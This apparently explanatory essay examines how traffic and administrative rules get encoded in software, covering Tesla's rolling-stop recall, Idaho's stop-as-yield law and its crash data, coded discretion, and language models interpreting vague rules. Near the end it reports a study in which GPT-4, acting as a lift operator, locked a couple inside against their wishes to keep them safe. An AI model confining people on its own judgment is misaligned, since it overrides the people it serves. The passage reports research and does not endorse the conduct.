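If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The conditions form a careful exception like one a legislature might write, and some American states give cyclists a similar exception at stop signs. But according to The Drive, most states required drivers to stop completely, and no federal rule covered rolling stops. NHTSA intervened because of the safety risk and, according to Insurance Journal (2022), cited the federal ban on selling vehicles with defects that pose such a risk.

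Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable the function with a software update. NHTSA (2022) described the problem as the function letting a car through an intersection without stopping first, so the function could be defective even when it worked as Tesla intended. The report estimated that all 53,822 recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect since Tesla had built the function deliberately.

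Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries in the 15 months since the update. This is weak evidence of safety because the recall report does not state how many times cars had used the function. The report also contains no crash data showing that the function was dangerous, only the general point that entering an intersection without a complete stop may increase the risk. A public proposal to change the rule could have required a trial and a count of near misses.

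Some violations are unintended. In 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same system because it could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). For example, a car might drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane, which was probably a malfunction, since it is hard to see why anyone would design a car to do that. Cars might also fail to stop completely, which could be a fault or a design choice. A police officer watching from the roadside could not tell which, but an investigator with the software and its design documents probably could.

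### Who gets the ticket?

Police can write a ticket in either case if there is someone they can cite. From July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets officers issue traffic citations to the manufacturers of driverless cars. The bill also requires emergency geofencing, the use of electronic boundaries to keep the vehicles out of an area during an emergency, according to *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026).

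Geofencing addresses vehicles that get in the way, which is a different problem from speeding or rolling stops. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that driverless cars are collecting more tickets, but many of the incidents in the article involve obstruction. In Austin, as many as five Waymo robotaxis blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting. A driver in California claimed that two Waymo vehicles had trapped her for nearly 50 minutes. On 4 July, several Waymo vehicles reportedly had technical trouble near San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, and one carrying two passengers drove over an exploding firework.

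The firework incident sounds like a malfunction. A car that blocks a street is harder to classify, because engineers often design vehicles to stop when they cannot find an acceptable path. The stop may be by design, even though nobody intended to obstruct an ambulance. If so, the software worked correctly, and the engineers need to reconsider the fallback.

The distinction also affects which penalty will work. A company has its own reasons to repair a fault that endangers passengers, and a citation gives it another. But if the company chose the violation to save time, it may treat occasional fines as a running cost. A regulator that asks how and why a violation happened, as the British Commissions proposed, is better able to order a change in the software.

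### Can strict compliance cause danger?

The blocked streets show that stopping is not always safe. A car that stays in its lane can delay an ambulance while obeying every rule about lane markings. A ranked list of rules can deal with this. Halder and colleagues' list places making way for ambulances above staying in the lane, and in one of their simulations the car moved aside for an ambulance and then returned to its lane. This is a good argument for letting emergencies override lesser rules, provided the software can recognise an emergency, but not for crossing a line merely to save time.

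Pedestrians had already stepped in front of automated vehicles many times during trials. Charles Fox, who studies such encounters using game theory, told the Commissions that if a vehicle always gives way, people will learn this and always take priority, leaving it unable to move forward. He concluded that engineers must program in a small probability of hitting someone or imposing some other penalty.

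The problem Fox describes is probably real, but the proposed remedy does not follow from it. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately making contact with them. A vehicle could creep forward and sound a warning while staying ready to stop. Many people would presumably move out of courtesy, though some would not. Other respondents suggested making it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle, but Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, strongly opposed laws that would stop people crossing where they wish. Such laws could also cause problems on country roads without pavements, where people have to walk in the road.

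Several respondents thought a vehicle might have to speed to avoid a crash. Amey, an infrastructure company, described a car overtaking a lorry travelling at 56 mph on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the outside lane. The car might have to exceed the limit to get past the moving lorry in time. If the car is travelling at 70 mph and must gain another 30 metres on the moving lorry before it can pull in, its options depend on how much road that takes.

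| Action | Distance the car travels |
|---|---|
| Finish overtaking at 70 mph | 150 m |
| Finish overtaking at 79 mph, assuming it gains the extra speed instantly | 103 m |
| Brake at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.3 s, until it stops | 71 m |

Speeding up shortens the manoeuvre considerably, but braking needs even less road. On these figures, a car with enough room to escape by speeding also has enough room to stop. The exceptions are when the road is wet or a vehicle behind is following too closely to brake in time. PACTS argued that engineers should program vehicles to avoid such situations, and the calculation mostly supports this.

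A more common worry is that a car that keeps exactly to the limit will drive more slowly than the traffic around it. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, told the Commissions that differences in speed between vehicles can be a significant factor in collisions, and that automated vehicles should arguably have some leeway in mixed traffic. Zurich Insurance added that slow vehicles can frustrate other drivers, and cited better safety on the A9, a major road in Scotland, after the limit for heavy lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph. But those lorries were obeying the new limit, so the A9 example supports raising limits that are too low rather than programming vehicles to break them.

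## What does the Idaho stop show about rewriting a rule that many people break?

When many people break a rule, a legislature can rewrite it instead of leaving police officers or manufacturers to decide how much to tolerate. Idaho did this in 1982, when it passed the first law in the United States that lets cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign. The law does not apply to cars, and legislators did not write it with machines in mind.

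Few cyclists make a complete stop when the road is clear. *Bicyclist Stop-as-Yield Law Analysis* (Jackson, Barlow and colleagues, 2024) is a draft study for the federal road-safety agency NHTSA that collects roadside observations from several places.

| City | Cross-traffic present? | Stopped completely | Slowed | Kept full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Yes | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Berkeley | No | 3% | 81% | 16% |
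| Chicago | Yes | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| Chicago | No | 2% | 43% | 55% |

The Berkeley figures come from only 73 cyclists, but most of them were already doing roughly what Idaho's law permits. The Chicago riders who kept full speed would break Idaho's law too, because it requires every cyclist to slow down. Drivers also roll through stop signs. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which perhaps only 20% stopped completely at all-way stops. No state has given drivers a similar exemption, so frequent violations alone were evidently not enough to change the rule.

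### A way to clear the courts

In 1982 Idaho's legislature was revising the state's traffic code to turn most minor traffic offences from crimes into civil offences. Bicycle Law's *Origins Of Idaho's "Stop As Yield" Law* (2009) describes how Carl Bianchi, a cyclist and the administrative director of the state's courts, used the revision to change the bicycle rules. Magistrates had complained to him that police were ticketing cyclists who didn't come to a complete stop with a foot on the ground. The magistrates considered riding this way common and practical, but the law gave them no option except a fine. They and Bianchi thought these "technical violations" were cluttering the courts.

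Bills to modernise the bicycle laws had failed in each of the two previous years. Bianchi drafted a new bicycle code, and the legislature included it in the much larger traffic bill. Most of the draft brought Idaho closer to a national model code, and the rolling stop was one of its many provisions.

This probably helped it pass. Bianchi wrote at the time that the League of American Wheelmen, a national cyclists' organisation, quietly opposed the rolling stop but did not want to start a debate that might endanger the provisions it liked. Pat Riceci, whom Bianchi named as the League's representative in the state, later told Bicycle Law that he remembered it differently.

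The Idaho stop was therefore originally meant mainly to save court time. Later campaigns elsewhere relied much more on safety claims, which the Idaho legislature had not tested.

### What section 49-720 requires

The current text, in the Idaho Legislature's *Stopping — Turn and stop signals*, sets out these duties for a cyclist at a stop sign:

1. Slow down and, "if required for safety", stop before entering the intersection.
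2. After slowing to a "reasonable speed" or stopping, yield to any vehicle that is in the intersection or close enough to be an "immediate hazard" while the cyclist crosses.
3. Turn or go straight on cautiously, without stopping if no stop was necessary.

At a steady red light, a cyclist must stop and yield to all other traffic, but may then proceed with caution while the light is still red. A cyclist turning right only has to slow to a reasonable speed and yield.

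Besides the vague words, a coder would find gaps. The stop-sign subsection requires cyclists to yield to vehicles but does not mention pedestrians, so the coder would have to look elsewhere in the traffic code for the duty to yield to them. The stop-sign subsection also names electric-assisted bicycles, but the red-light subsection does not, so whether someone on an electric-assisted bicycle may ride through a red light depends on how the rest of the code defines "bicycle".

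The red-light rule was less clear before 2005. It required cyclists to stop before entering the intersection, with exceptions for right turns and for left turns onto one-way streets. It did not specify whether a cyclist going straight on could proceed after stopping or had to wait for green. Police asked the legislature to clarify this. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1131* (2005) added that cyclists must yield to all other traffic and may then proceed. It passed the Senate by 29 votes to 3 and the House by 47 to 17, and took effect on 1 July 2005, although some later accounts give 2006.

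The amendment changed the law on left turns, although according to the bill's statement of purpose it did not change the law on turns. Cyclists could previously turn left on red onto a one-way street without stopping, but the new text allows this only "after stopping and yielding to other traffic". A coder who relied on the statement of purpose would encode the wrong rule for left turns.

### Twelve versions of the rule

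For 35 years, Idaho was the only state with such a law. By mid-2026, twelve states had one, according to *South Carolina Passed the Bicycle Safety Stop. When’s our turn?*, a page from CalBike, a Californian cycling group that campaigns for such a law. The table combines CalBike's list with details from Jackson and colleagues.

| State | Year passed | May cyclists go on a steady red after stopping? | Other features |
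|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 1982 | Yes | Right turns on red without stopping |
| Delaware | 2017 | No | Only on roads with one or two lanes |
| Arkansas | 2019 | Yes | |
| Oregon | 2019 | No | Cyclists may also treat flashing red lights as yield signs |
| Washington | 2020 | No | |
| North Dakota | 2021 | No | Only on roads with one or two lanes |
| Oklahoma | 2021 | Yes | |
| Utah | 2021 | From age 16, after waiting 90 seconds | Not at active railway crossings |
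| Colorado | 2022 | Yes | Riders under 15 need an adult with them; a reasonable speed is below 10 mph |
| Minnesota | 2023 | No | |
| New Mexico | 2025 | Yes | |
| South Carolina | 2026 | Yes | Right turns on red without stopping |

Washington, D.C., passed a stop-as-yield law in 2022, and Anchorage, Alaska, has had a local one since 2023.

North Dakota's law addresses an objection that Ralph Hirsch, the League's national legislative director, raised to Idaho's new law in 1982. Hirsch pointed out that the model code presumed that a driver who passed a yield sign and then had a collision in the intersection was at fault. Idaho's law had no such clause for cyclists, which Hirsch thought would make fault harder to establish. In North Dakota, if a cyclist rolls past a stop sign and then has a collision, the collision is evidence that the cyclist failed to yield.

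New Mexico's law letting cyclists treat stop signs as yields took effect on 1 July 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Antoinette Sedillo Lopez, told a committee that riders already behaved this way to keep their momentum, as The Durango Herald reported. The New Mexico Department of Transportation has described the rule in two ways. Kozub, who analysed the bill for the department, wrote that cyclists could pass a stop sign without stopping if no pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle was approaching. The department's *Bicyclists can now treat stop signs as yields, red lights as stops* (2025) tells the public that cyclists may go without a full stop if it is safe, yielding as necessary. If a car is approaching from 400 metres away, the cyclist must stop under the first description but not under the second.

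The newest law has its own drafting problem. The South Carolina General Assembly's *S. 812* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 May 2026, requires a cyclist at a stop sign to slow down, stop if necessary to avoid an immediate hazard, and enter cautiously and yield. The next subsection lets a cyclist who has slowed down proceed "without stopping at the stop sign", and does not mention the requirement to stop for hazards. Read literally, it lets the cyclist keep going in front of a truck, while the previous subsection requires the same cyclist to stop.

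A court would be unlikely to accept the literal reading, because it would defeat the purpose of requiring a stop and conflicts with the word "cautiously". But a program needs an explicit priority between the two subsections. Without one, a Catala program would halt with an error.

### Why governors and police objected

Children were the main worry from the start. One Idaho police sergeant asked why a small child should exercise judgment at an intersection when the state did not let people drive until they were 16. The Boise police also objected, "You can't design laws for the skilled minority." Eric Guise, a former bicycle coordinator for the county around Boise, disagreed, arguing that lawmakers should design the rules for competent riders so that bicycles could be useful transport.

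California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2021 for a similar reason, calling it "especially concerning for children", who might misjudge the speed of cars. The next year, legislators proposed a version for adults only, but withdrew it because they expected another veto. San Francisco's mayor had already vetoed a local ordinance on safety grounds, according to Boise State Public Radio's *The origin of the Idaho Stop*. The transport department in Washington, D.C., also objected to the city's law because it thought heavy traffic and complex intersections made the rule unsuitable there.

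A minimum age partly addresses the objection about children, though younger riders may still copy the adults they see. To enforce it, an officer also has to tell a 14-year-old from a 15-year-old on a moving bicycle.

Other opponents wanted the same rules for everyone, so that drivers could predict what cyclists would do. This argument is weaker where cyclists seldom stop, because the uniform rule then gives drivers a false expectation. John Williams, who edited a cycling magazine, objected that if a stop sign was there for a good reason, saving a cyclist's momentum should come second, and if it was not, cyclists and drivers should get it removed. Removing needless signs would help everyone, but it would not address signs that are needed at rush hour but not at midnight.

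Supporters reply that a rolling stop saves effort and gets cyclists out of the intersection sooner. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a cyclist who rolls through at 5 mph needs 25% less energy to return to 10 mph than one who stops. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so the rolling cyclist needs $(10^2 - 5^2)/10^2 = 0.75$ times as much energy. Some supporters also want to remove a reason for police to stop cyclists selectively. In New York City, cyclists of colour received a disproportionate share of bicycle tickets.

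### What the crash figures can show

Meggs (2010), in *Bicycle Safety and Choice*, found that cyclist injuries in Idaho fell by 14.5% in the year after the law passed. Supporters often quote this figure, but it compares two years in a single state. Without a control (a similar place that did not change its law), it can't show whether injuries would have fallen anyway. There was also no measure of how much people cycled. If a wet spring had kept 15% of riders at home, injuries could have fallen by about as much even if each trip was just as dangerous. The total also included many types of collision that had nothing to do with stop signs.

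Meggs also compared Boise with Californian cities, using injuries per bicycle commuter. Jackson and colleagues found inconsistent arithmetic in an earlier version of this comparison. They also noted that a quarter of the injured cyclists in California were 15 or younger, an age group that rarely commutes to work.

The Delaware figures are somewhat better. Bike Delaware, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the law, compared the 30 months before it took effect in October 2017 with the 30 months after. Bicycle crashes at stop signs fell by 23%, while all other bicycle crashes fell by 8%. The other crashes provide a rough control. If stop-sign crashes would also have fallen by 8% without the law, the remaining reduction is

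$$1 - \frac{0.77}{0.92} \approx 16\%.$$

NHTSA's 2023 *Bicyclist “Stop-As-Yield” Laws and Safety Fact Sheet* gives the 23% but leaves out the 8%. Even the smaller figure depends on the assumption that the share of cycling on roads with stop signs stayed the same, which nobody measured.

A 2013 study by Whyte, which Jackson and colleagues summarise, compared Boise with Champaign-Urbana in Illinois, which has a similar density and street grid but no stop-as-yield law. Using police reports from 2007 to 2011, Whyte compared the proportions of crashes that caused serious, minor or no injuries, and found no significant difference at stop signs. But these proportions don't show how often crashes happen. A city with 20 serious crashes out of 100 has the same proportion as one with 200 out of 1,000.

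Jackson and colleagues used a stronger design. They chose four metropolitan areas where a law took effect between 2017 and 2020, paired each with an area in a neighbouring state, and compared the two years before the law with the two years after. They reported lower crash rates, especially at suburban stop signs and at urban traffic lights. They found no sign that more children were involved in crashes or that cyclists became more reckless, although police had not recorded behaviour consistently.

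There were very few crashes. The study's tables also appear to swap Spokane and Coeur d'Alene, because its breakdown of injured cyclists by sex gives Coeur d'Alene the totals that the crash tables list for Spokane. With that corrected, the counts at stop signs are as follows.

| Area with a new law | Before | After | Comparison area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dover, Delaware | 7 | 7 | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | 40 | 28 |
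| Little Rock, Arkansas | 24 | 28 | Shreveport, Louisiana | 8 | 14 |
| Spokane, Washington | 64 | 53 | Coeur d'Alene, Idaho | 18 | 4 |
| Bend, Oregon | 14 | 18 | Boise, Idaho | 117 | 60 |

Among the areas with new stop-as-yield laws, only Spokane had fewer stop-sign crashes afterward, and crashes in its comparison area fell by a much larger proportion. The two Idaho areas had had such a law since 1982, so Jackson and colleagues checked whether the areas with new laws became more like the Idaho areas, and reported that they did.

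The reported benefit depends on the statistical adjustments. The pandemic changed travel during three of the four comparisons. Jackson and colleagues found no continuous local counts of cyclists, so they estimated cycling from census answers about commuting and 2019 data from Strava, a fitness app.

Jackson and colleagues also used the logarithm of the running total of crashes in their models, which could account for part of the apparent reduction. In a town with exactly one crash a month, the thirteenth crash raises the total by 8%, but the thirty-seventh raises it by less than 3%. The percentage growth slows even though the town is no safer. They do not describe a correction for this.

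*Evaluate the Safety Effects of Adopting a Stop-as-Yield Law for Cyclists* (Mahdinia, Griswold and colleagues, 2024) compared five states with such laws to neighbouring states without them and found no significant change in cyclist crashes. Counting crashes across whole states provided more crashes to analyse but made an effect at stop signs harder to detect. If a tenth of crashes happened at stop signs and a law prevented a fifth of those, the state's total would fall by only 2%.

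Neither 2024 study found that the laws made cycling more dangerous, which is evidence against the opponents' main fear. The evidence that the laws make cycling safer is much weaker than NHTSA's fact sheet suggests.

After learning about the law, cyclists in a driving and cycling simulator at Oregon State University preferred to yield and crossed faster, while drivers approached at a similar speed or more slowly, Planetizen (2024) reported. But in a survey that Jackson and colleagues cite, only 43% of Idaho cyclists and about 23% of other Idaho residents said they were familiar with the law, some four decades after it passed. Cyclists who already roll through stop signs can comply with the law without knowing it, but drivers who don't know it may expect cyclists to stop.

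### Encoding a stop and a yield

At an ordinary stop sign, a cyclist must stop and then yield. The Idaho law changes the first duty and keeps the second.

```
Ordinary rule
    the cyclist may enter if
        speed has fallen to zero at the line, and
        no vehicle is an immediate hazard

Idaho rule
    the cyclist may enter if
        speed has fallen to a reasonable speed, and
        no vehicle is an immediate hazard
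```

The stopping condition needs little more than a speed of zero at the line. A coder would have to allow for sensor error and decide where the line is if the road has no marking. Some Idaho police apparently also expected a foot on the ground, so a rider balancing on a stationary bike would not count as stopped. But these are small choices, and once someone has made them, different programs should give the same answer.

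Both rules require a judgment about hazards, but a program can detect one kind of violation of the ordinary rule without that judgment, because a cyclist who never fully stopped broke the law even if the road was empty. Under the Idaho rule, whether a cyclist who slowed to 8 mph broke the law depends on visibility, the road surface and any approaching cars.

One way to encode "immediate hazard" is to ask whether a car would reach the cyclist's path before the cyclist had cleared it. If the cyclist crosses a width $w$ at speed $u$, and the car approaches at speed $v$, the car must be at least

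$$d = v\left(\frac{w}{u} + m\right)$$

away, where $m$ is a safety margin in seconds. A cyclist crossing 10 metres at 4 m/s, or about 9 mph, needs 2.5 seconds. In that time a car at 13.4 m/s, about 30 mph, travels 33.5 metres. A one-second margin, which Maierhofer's intersection study used for crossing ahead of another vehicle, raises the distance to 46.9 metres. If the car is 40 metres away, the cyclist may go under the first version but must yield under the second.

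The answer also depends on how the cyclist enters.

| Cyclist | Time to cross | Distance with no margin | Distance with a one-second margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls through at 4 m/s | 2.5 s | 33.5 m | 46.9 m |
| Rolls through at 2 m/s | 5 s | 67 m | 80.4 m |
| Starts from a stop and accelerates at 1 m/s² | 4.5 s | 59.9 m | 73.3 m |

These figures leave out the bicycle's length, which would increase all of them. They support the claim that a cyclist who keeps moving spends less time in the intersection. They also show that a coder can't set the two vague terms separately, because a lower "reasonable speed" makes more distant cars an immediate hazard.

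A low speed also lets the cyclist stop after seeing a car. Suppose a cyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². Stopping takes about 8 metres from 10 mph and 14 metres from 15 mph. If a hedge hides the side road until the cyclist is 10 metres from the line, the cyclist can stop before the line from 10 mph but not from 15 mph.

Colorado's 2018 law, which allowed towns to adopt the Idaho stop, defined a reasonable speed as below 15 mph, and the 2022 statewide law reduced this to 10 mph. A program can check such a limit easily, but 9 mph may still be too fast at a blind corner on a wet road.

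Idaho brought its law closer to what cyclists do by replacing a clear-cut rule with one that requires judgment, which made the law harder to encode. The old rule was easy to check but produced the tickets that the magistrates thought pointless. The new rule lets cyclists respond to the actual traffic, but it leaves "reasonable" and "immediate" for someone else to define. Tesla's recalled rolling-stop function had the definite limits that Idaho's law lacks, though no legislature had approved them for cars.

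South Carolina's Act uses both approaches at red lights. A motorcyclist must stop for 120 seconds before riding through, while a cyclist may go as soon as no traffic is an immediate hazard. Software can time the motorcyclist's wait, which lasts two minutes even at an empty intersection. But after the wait, the motorcyclist must still determine that "it is safe to proceed".

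## Does encoding force discretion to be settled in advance?

A police officer enforcing South Carolina's red-light rule can judge whether each motorcyclist's crossing is safe as it happens. A programmer has to write the test for safety before the motorcyclist arrives, which suggests a general argument:

1. A program returns an answer for every input.
2. Programmers write the instructions that produce the answer before any case arises.
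3. Programmers therefore decide in advance every question that the law left open.

Hartzog and colleagues make this argument about automated policing, where they think algorithms "require all contextual decisions to be made ex ante", or beforehand. Software works from a simplified model of the world that real situations often don't fit. In one of their examples, a robotic car slides through a stop sign on snow but records a stop because its wheels weren't turning. In another, a car crawls along a motorway at 15 mph because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic construction sign. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) makes the stronger claim that regulation by code is always more specific and less flexible than the legal text behind it.

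### What the argument assumes

The first step is true only in a weak sense. A program has to do something with each input, but it doesn't have to decide the case. Catala stops with an error when two unranked rules apply, and the 1986 program for the British Nationality Act could answer that Peter was a citizen "if he is of good character". The second step matters only if the inputs are plain facts, such as a date or a speed, but an input can also be a judgement an official makes when the case arises. Even with factual inputs, the conclusion follows only if nobody can change the program's answer afterwards.

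The argument therefore works best against systems that act on sensor data without human review. An automated vehicle has to act before a person could judge the situation, whereas a benefits office can usually delay a decision for a day while an official reads the file.

Even an office that leaves some questions to a person must decide in advance which questions those are, what information the person sees, and what happens if the person never replies. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter from the COHUBICOL project, Diver adds that a coder reduces every future case to a set of variables and assumes that they cover everything relevant.

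This assumption is riskier for some laws than for others. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) describes Schild and Zeleznikow's classification of laws by whether all the relevant issues are known. All of them are known when a driver loses a licence over a blood alcohol level, but only some are known for dangerous driving. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar view among Australian commentators, who consider code suitable for prescriptive rules but want a person to decide wherever the law calls for judgement.

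### One excuse, five programs

A hypothetical rule reads, "A person who misses an appointment without reasonable excuse must pay $50." Ana misses a 9 a.m. appointment because her son has a fever, and she phones the office at 9:40. Under the written rule, a caseworker can listen to her and decide whether her excuse is reasonable. The office could encode the rule in at least five ways.

| Design | Result for Ana | Judgement that remains | What the office has fixed |
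|---|---|---|---|
| An official enters whether the excuse is reasonable | Depends on the official | All of it | Who decides, and what an empty box means |
| The program returns "undetermined" | Undetermined until someone decides | All of it | Where such cases go, and what happens meanwhile |
| The program runs two readings | Fee under the narrow one, no fee under the broad one | The choice between the two | The list of readings |
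| Illness excuses anyone who phones within an adjustable time limit | Fee if the limit is 30 minutes, no fee if it is 60 | None for the caseworker, but a manager can change the limit | Which excuses count |
| The fee applies unless a listed exception defeats it | Fee, if the list has only hospital treatment and court hearings | None for the caseworker, but a manager can add exceptions | The current list |

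Asking an official takes one line of code.

```
fee_due = missed_appointment and not official_accepts_excuse
```

But if the software treats an empty box as "false", Ana pays whenever the official hasn't reviewed her file. A program that returns "undetermined" avoids this by using a third value, "unknown", alongside true and false. The fee is due only if the person missed the appointment and had no reasonable excuse, so if the person attended, the program can answer without knowing about the excuse.

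| Missed the appointment? | Reasonable excuse? | Fee due? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Unknown | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Unknown | Undetermined |

If 900 of 1,000 people turn up, officials have at most 100 excuses to consider. But Ana still needs an answer eventually, and an office that deducts the $50 in the meantime has little reason to decide quickly.

The program with two readings can settle more cases without an official. On the narrow reading, an excuse counts only if it made attendance impossible. On the broad reading, it counts if a conscientious person might have stayed away. Someone who was unconscious in hospital owes nothing on either reading, and someone who forgot owes $50 on both. Ana's case goes to an official because the two readings give different results. But an official who thinks that the fever excuses her absence, though not the 40-minute delay in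 phoning, won't find that view among the program's options.

An adjustable limit moves discretion from the caseworker to the manager who sets the limit. Red-light cameras often have a setting like this. Hartzog and colleagues mention a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light turns red, during which a car at 30 mph travels between 1.3 and 2.7 metres. The same grace period applies to a driver who misjudged the light and to one taking somebody to hospital.

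Defeasible rules make later corrections easy. The office can add an exception for a sick child without changing the rest of the code. If Ana's case prompts that change, it helps others but not her, unless the office also refunds her. A catch-all exception for "any other reason an official accepts" would help Ana too, because the program would then wait for an official's judgement.

Software can also check an official's reasoning without supplying the answer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) accepts that open-textured law may have no single correct encoding, but argues that a machine could check that an argument covers all the required factors, in the correct order, with valid steps between them. A program could reject a decision about Ana that never mentioned her son's illness, though it could not tell whether the official had weighed the illness fairly.

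### School places in Madrid

Arias and colleagues combined several of these designs in s(LAW), a system they tried on the rules for allocating secondary school places in the Madrid region. It automates the parts of the decision that the law fixes and shows officials the lawful options for the rest.

In the encoding, a pupil usually has to meet one condition from each of two lists. The first list includes belonging to a large family, and the second includes having a sibling at the school or living nearby. "Nearby" means in the same educational district, except in a case of force majeure, which is an unforeseeable event that nobody could have avoided with due care. The regulations don't define cases of force majeure in advance, so the encoding contains two rules that depend on each other.

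```
force_majeure if not no_force_majeure
no_force_majeure if not force_majeure
```

Either there is force majeure or there isn't, but the rules don't determine which, so the system works out the consequences of each. One of the six test pupils comes from a large family but lives outside the district and has no sibling at the school. This pupil can get a place if there is force majeure, but not otherwise. The system does the same when documents are missing, for example when nobody knows whether a family receives a certain benefit.

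The system's written explanations state each assumption, but the article's summary of results lists the pupil from outside the district simply as a "yes". This shows how easily an assumption can be lost when someone shortens the output.

School councils also have a small discretionary power to add a criterion of their own. The encoding accepts one that favours foreign pupils, because it promotes diversity, and rejects as racial discrimination one that favours a particular ethnic group. The school still chooses, but only among criteria that the coder has classified as lawful. In the published code, promoting diversity is the only proper purpose. Yet Arias and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that a school may give points to a child whose mother has suffered gender-based violence and lives near the school. If a school adopted this criterion, it would have no effect until somebody changed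 the code.

The division of work in s(LAW) resembles how Spanish courts review discretionary decisions. Judges check whether the right body made the decision, followed the procedure and got the facts right, but they don't choose among the lawful options. According to Arias and colleagues, most Spanish legal scholars reject full automation where officials have discretion.

### Choices that nobody sees

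Making a choice explicit is different from settling it in advance. An official can leave a question open until a case arises and then explain the answer in writing, while a programmer can settle the same question beforehand without telling anyone.

| | People can see the choice | The choice is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled beforehand** | A published 60-minute limit for phoning in | An empty box that the software treats as "no excuse" |
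| **Open until the case arises** | A caseworker's written reasons for accepting an excuse | A police officer who lets a speeding driver go and records nothing |

The OECD wants discretionary elements of a law to stay visible when governments encode it, but software can remove a choice that staff used to have. This can happen unintentionally if a form lacks a field for that choice. Diver describes a report by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, on Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's digital welfare benefit. The charity found that the software's rules differed from the legislation and that staff could not work around the errors, for example by taking some claims early where that would have been fair. The charity thought careful design could have avoided some of these problems.

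Staff who think a system produces unfair results may also find ways around it, and Diver warns that this could make administration less transparent than when it was done on paper. A caseworker who couldn't enter Ana's excuse might record that she had attended. Ana would avoid the fee, but anyone who later studied the office's records would conclude that the rule was working well.

Encoding may also affect discretion before anyone writes code. If a government favours laws that are easy to automate, as Denmark does, ministers may drop policies that depend on judgement. Diver considers this a risk even where the code has no legal force. Comparing the statute with the code would not show that a policy had been dropped, because both would contain the same simple rule.

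### When a language model reads the rule

A language model can apply a rule in its original wording, so nobody has to define "reasonable excuse" in code. The office could give a model Ana's explanation and ask whether she owes $50. But the model has to interpret the phrase to answer, and its interpretation depends partly on training that took place before her case arose.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

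Their main experiments used 56 rules adapted from the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude. These are not statutes, but many are just as vague, such as a rule that a reply must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five language models judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half the conversations. For a rule that replies must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%.

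To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy,

$$D = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of judges who gave answer $y$. On a yes-or-no question, $D$ is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

He and colleagues then tested two remedies on 5,000 conversations. The first was to tell all the models to interpret a rule in the same way. They wrote 12 such instructions based on legal practice, including one to read the rule narrowly and one to read it broadly. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. But the effect varied, and on one of the five rules only a few of the instructions reduced disagreement.

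The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A single model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction, while a smaller model searched for wording that would make the 12 answers agree. Across the five rules tested, average disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

One rewritten rule shows how this can happen. The original required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the new version required it not to "promote or condone" them. A reply that contains only a pasta recipe plainly satisfies the new version, but whether it satisfies the original depends on whether silence counts as opposition. The rewrite removed the disagreement by replacing a duty to act with a prohibition. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a legislature would surely regard the two as different laws. He et al.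 acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. All five judge models were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might disagree less.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) questions whether agreement is the right goal. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate readings and a model returns just one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. The paper is a conceptual analysis rather than an experiment, but its examples are real. In an insurance case, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". It answered yes, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. A school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", a test for which the Bible is a borderline case.

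Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret the 85% figure as a sign that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity. If all five models had agreed, the rule would have been just as contestable, but nobody would have noticed. This objection is good where a rule depends on contested values, but weaker for a $50 fee. Ana and a neighbour with the same story should get the same result, and that consistency has some value even if the reading is debatable.

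A method attributed to Dave Wilner has a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy to a case, and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This resembles running several readings side by side, except that nobody has to write the readings in advance. It would miss a case where the model gave the same questionable answer to every paraphrase.

### Is discretion worth keeping?

Hartzog and colleagues think that many laws make sense only because enforcing them takes effort. Legislatures set speed limits assuming that police would catch few violations and ignore some of those. In the researchers' ticketing experiment, however, a one-hour commute could produce more than 500 tickets. They propose that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human effort at another. For example, a city that installs speed cameras could have a person review each suspected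 violation or hear each appeal.

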